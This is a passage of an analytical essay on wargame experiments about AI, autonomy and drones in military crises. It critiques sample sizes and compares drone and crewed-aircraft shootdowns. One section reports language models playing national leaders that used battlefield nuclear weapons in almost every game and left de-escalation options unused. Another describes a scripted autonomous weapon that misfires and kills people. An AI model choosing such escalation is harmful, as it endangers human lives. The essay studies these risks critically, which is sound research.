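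The groups differed significantly only in round three, when players who knew Purple's AI chose limited strikes and players who didn't know it chose stronger ones, though still without nuclear weapons. TheRSecond group argued that a hard blow would prevent a larger war and make up for what they didn't know. This is probably the experiment's most useful result, because militaries keep their software secret, so the group facing unknown AI was in the more realistic position.

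### How much the CSIS result can bear

CSIS concluded that its findings run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Only one group knew how capable the rival's AI was, so comparing the groups can show the effect of that knowledge but not of AI itself. CSIS acknowledges the gap and suggests that future games include a rival with no AI.

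The sample is also too small for "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With groups of 14 and 15, the smallest difference they can expect to find is roughly

2.8 × √(1/14 + 1/15) ≈ 1.04 standard deviations.

That is a very large effect, and would mean that the average player in one group was more aggressive than about 84 per cent of the other group. An effect half that size would still matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis, but an experiment this small would miss it about three times in four. The players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

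The same caution applies to the positive result, because the study describes at least six comparisons between the groups and only one was significant. If the groups did not really differ and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant by chance about 26 per cent of the time. The round-three finding is worth repeating with more players before anyone bases policy on it.

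The games also did not include machines reacting to machines, because people made all of Green's choices and Purple followed a script. CSIS argues that an algorithm trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of software that estimates a rival's intentions over days. The argument is less reassuring for a missile defence system that has seconds to classify one object, as the Patriot accidents in Iraq showed.

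### An AI weapon that misfires

In a larger game from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, players were asked directly how much control to give a weapon. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The scenario is set in 2026, when small Chinese militia vessels are crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan and the group's crews can't keep up with the threats. The players act as senior officials and advise the president on whether to switch on a new AI system that links the ships' defences.

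Teams could let an AI system choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person fires, or leave both to people. The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), gives them a reason to choose full autonomy by describing the system as 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat when it fires without waiting for a person. The president's first priority is to protect American lives, and the third is to avoid escalation.

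Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy in tests (70–85 or 95–99 per cent) and the crew's training (basic or extensive). Neither had a detectable effect on what the human teams chose. This is surprising, since a 30 per cent error rate is very different from a 1 per cent error rate, but 48 teams is a small sample. If the teams were split evenly between two conditions and half of those in one chose some action, about 87 per cent of those in the other would have to choose it for there to be a good chance of detecting the difference.

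In the second half of the game, the president activates the weapon regardless of what the players advised. It fires on the militia vessels and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Some teams are then told that China has claimed the seas and airspace around Taiwan, while others are told that it has called for calm and pulled its vessels back from the carrier group. China's response changed what the players chose. Because the accident was scripted, the game can't show how likely one is, but it does suggest that people pay attention to how the other side behaves afterwards. An accident need not lead straight to war if people have time to see how the other side responds.

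The journalist Joshua Keating later played the game from the Chinese side. Keating (2026) recounts in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that every group kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In his group's game, the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans. RAND's players had been more willing to use full autonomy. But in the Senkaku exercise they used it for missile defences, which mainly shoot at missiles, while the Hoover system could fire on vessels with people aboard.

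Lamparth and colleagues also had three older OpenAI models simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were poor at playing particular people, as describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results.

### Language models as leaders

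In studies published in 2026, language models play the leaders. Kenneth Payne of King's College London found that they used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that eight de-escalation options, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, went unused in 21 games. This fits RAND's expectation about machines and de-escalation, but the design of the game may matter as much as the model. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis in which the models kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their models wrote their own moves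 while Payne's picked from a menu, so they don't know which difference mattered. A more cautious machine isn't necessarily safer. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI-run American council was more measured than a human one, but China invaded Taiwan in the AI's game and backed down in the humans'. All these studies test a machine's judgement and not its reaction speed, because the game waits for each move, however long the model takes.

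## How people respond when a drone is shot down

In RAND's game, the crisis became much more dangerous after the first human deaths, but one game can't show that the deaths were the cause. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this by running the same crisis seven times and changing only the aircraft that the United States lost. Lin-Greenberg, a scholar and US Air Force reserve officer, recruited 28 players with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones.

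### Seven games, two aircraft

The players acted as military planners at an American air operations centre. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, has a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

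All four teams that lost a drone responded, but none recommended strikes. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another threatened sanctions, added fighter escorts and warned that it would use force next time. The third protested diplomatically, raised its alert level and sent another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth flew a show of force near the border.

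All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Only one team that lost a drone was willing to recover the wreckage, and only "if easy". The teams that chose strikes tried to keep them small. One planned to hit a single missile site from Dakastan's side of the border, and another chose aircraft hangars because few people were likely to be inside.

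### Calculation and anger

Lin-Greenberg proposed two reasons why losing a drone should lead to a milder response. First, a government retaliates to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapons used in the last one or by showing that attacks will be punished, and it has less reason to do this when the loss is small. Second, anger makes people want to punish the attacker and accept more risk in doing so, and losing a drone should provoke less anger.

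Players' reasoning was mostly strategic, according to note-takers' records of the discussions. All three teams that lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again, while none of the drone teams did. Anger was less evident. Players who had lost a drone made jokes ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three crewed-aircraft teams showed some desire to punish Katunia. Nobody used words like "vengeance", possibly because military training in the laws of war discourages it.

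The two groups had some similar worries. Three of the four drone teams and two of the other three teams worried about looking weak. Six of the seven teams worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation. Neither worry can explain much of the difference in how the two groups responded.

The wish to weaken Katunia divides the groups perfectly, but it is hard to separate from the decision itself. A team that has decided to bomb missile launchers will naturally say it wants Katunia to have fewer of them. The discussions are therefore better evidence of how players justified their choices than of what caused them.

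### How much seven games can show

Because teammates influence each other, Lin-Greenberg counts each game as one observation, and he says that so small a sample rules out statistical inference. The following calculation is not his. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes in any case. The number of ways to choose which three teams lose a crewed aircraft is

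7! ÷ (3! × 4!) = 35

Only one of those 35 choices puts all three aggressive teams in the crewed group. If each game is an independent observation, random assignment alone would produce this split about 3 per cent of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the aircraft mattered in this scenario.

These games are poor evidence of how much having a crew aboard mattered. No team recommended a strike in the four drone games, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance that a drone team would recommend one runs from 0 to 60 per cent. Teams recommended strikes in all three crewed games, which gives an interval of 29 to 100 per cent. The two aircraft also differed in several ways at once. The Liberty had people aboard, those people died, and the plane cost $17 million, compared with about $4 million for a Predator.

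### When the pilot survives

To separate the effect of deaths from the effect of having a crew aboard, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers about a similar shootdown. They chose one of five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. Some read that the pilot was killed, others that he had been captured or rescued. On average, officers responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived.

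*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) gives detailed figures for two similar surveys, one of 78 officers and one of 1,609 American adults. The table shows the share who chose a military response, either a show of force or an airstrike.

| What happened | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot killed | 81% | 47% |
| Pilot captured | 68% | 50% |
| Pilot rescued | 53% | 36% |
| Drone lost | 37% | 20% |

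When the pilot was rescued, 10 of 19 officers chose a military response, compared with 7 of 19 when the aircraft was a drone. The groups were so small that this is weak evidence of a difference. But each group in the public survey had about 400 people, so the gap there is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lin-Greenberg suggests that shooting at a crewed plane shows a willingness to kill Americans, whether or not anybody dies.

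The officers also showed less restraint than the wargame teams when a drone was shot down. Four of the 19 officers who read about a lost drone wanted an airstrike, but none of the four teams that lost a drone had recommended one. Discussion may have moderated the teams, or there may have been too few teams for any to recommend an airstrike.

### Easier to shoot down, easier to send

If governments tolerate losing drones, their rivals have less reason to avoid shooting them down. The same 78 officers also read about an attack aircraft that approached a coalition base in the Middle East and ignored radio calls. Of the 39 officers who read that it was a drone, 20 would have shot it down, compared with 4 of the 39 who read that it was a crewed jet.

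In a similar incident in the wargame, teams facing a jet looked for innocent explanations, wondering whether the pilot was defecting, lost or flying with a broken radio. Teams facing a drone were quicker to assume hostile intent and often skipped steps that would have let it leave. One of these teams fired no warning shots because nobody was aboard to see them.

Drones may also make governments more willing to start an operation. When the teams had to choose an aircraft to watch the Katunian border, six of the seven sent only a drone, and the seventh sent a drone and a crewed plane. This shows that the players preferred drones, but not that drones led to extra missions, because the scenario required every team to send an aircraft.

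In a survey about bombing a chemical weapons laboratory, 77 per cent of the public approved of using drones when success was likely, compared with 61 per cent for crewed aircraft and 53 per cent for ground troops. The odds of success mattered more than the type of force, and approval of the drone mission fell to 40 per cent when success was unlikely. In a smaller public survey that asked people whether they would launch the operation themselves, the type of force made no clear difference.

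Altmann and Sauer wrote that wargames had recently confirmed that uncrewed systems raise the risk of military force. They cite one exercise, CNAS's *Game of Drones* (2016), which ran for two days at the National Defense University in Washington in October 2015. Gettinger, a drone researcher, reported in the magazine Motherboard that four teams of six played against each other, and that drones sometimes helped prevent escalation because no pilot was at risk. The exercise is therefore mixed evidence for the claim. To confirm it, the organisers would have needed to run matching games in which the players had only crewed aircraft.

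### Adding up the risk

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones encourage governments to use force but make the resulting operations less likely to grow into wider conflicts. In a review of the book, Alnajar objects that it never adds the two effects together, so readers cannot tell whether drones reduce violence overall.

The total depends on the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. The number of incidents in turn depends on how often a government flies and how often its rival shoots. Take a hypothetical government that replaces its crewed reconnaissance planes with drones:

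- **With crewed planes**, it flies 100 missions a year. Its rival shoots down 2 per cent of them, and half of those shootdowns escalate. The expected number of escalations is 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.
- **With drones**, it flies 200 missions. Its rival shoots down 10 per cent, and only 5 per cent of those shootdowns escalate. The expected number is 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1.

These numbers are invented, although the fivefold rise in the chance of a shootdown matches the officers' answers about the approaching aircraft. Each drone shootdown is ten times less likely to escalate than a crewed one, but there are ten times as many, so the number of escalations stays the same. If 10 per cent of drone shootdowns escalated instead of 5, that number would double, and seven wargames are too few to show which rate is right.

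Drones would come out better in this calculation if the escalations they caused were also milder, which is plausible, and worse if the government kept flying its crewed planes and added the drones to them.

### Real shootdowns

Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 come close to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

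The two cases differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. Russia could deny that the drone was its own, and it could hardly have retaliated while doing so. Denial is much harder when a pilot has been killed or captured. Also, after Turkey shot down the jet, Russia directed its military response at Turkey's allies in Syria, not at Turkey itself.

The American drone that Iran shot down in June 2019 is a less clear example of restraint. It cost $130 million, far more than the crewed plane in the wargame. President Trump stressed that "We had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But Trump also said that he had called off airstrikes on Iranian territory ten minutes before they were due.

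More recent incidents mostly fit the pattern. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and resumed its flights but did not retaliate. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that in 2025 NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. The officers in the survey about the approaching aircraft made the same distinction between drones and crewed planes.

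A drone can also cause serious escalation if it kills people. In January 2024 a drone from an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and five days later the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Players in Lin-Greenberg's games showed restraint after a drone was shot down, but nothing in the games suggests that governments would show the same restraint after an attack by a drone.

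Real cases can't replace the experiments, because governments choose where to send drones and may avoid using them where a loss would matter most. Lin-Greenberg replies that governments also use drones where important interests are at stake, citing China's flights over disputed waters and US deployments in the Baltic region. These examples show that some drone missions have high stakes, but not that the stakes are as high on average as in crewed missions.

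### Restraint takes time

Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to respond to the loss of a remotely flown aircraft. One of the drone teams first agreed to destroy the missile site that had shot down the Predator, then worried about escalation and settled for a show of force. Trump's similar decision in 2019 took less time, but still minutes. An autonomous weapon set to return fire would have hit the missile site before anybody could reconsider.

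Designers could try to build the players' restraint into the software. A military knows which of its own aircraft have crews, so it could forbid an automatic response when it loses a drone. The enemy could then shoot down its drones without facing an automatic response, and a commander who depended on them might not accept the rule. MIT News quotes Lin-Greenberg listing the effect of greater autonomy among the questions his research leaves open.

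Without such a rule, an autonomous weapon that returned fire could cause the first deaths of the crisis within seconds, because missile sites usually have people at them. The drone teams had stayed calm because no one had died. One player argued against a strike because it could kill Katunian troops, and the crisis would then no longer be about a machine. After such deaths, the other side's leaders would be in the same position as the three teams that had lost a crew.
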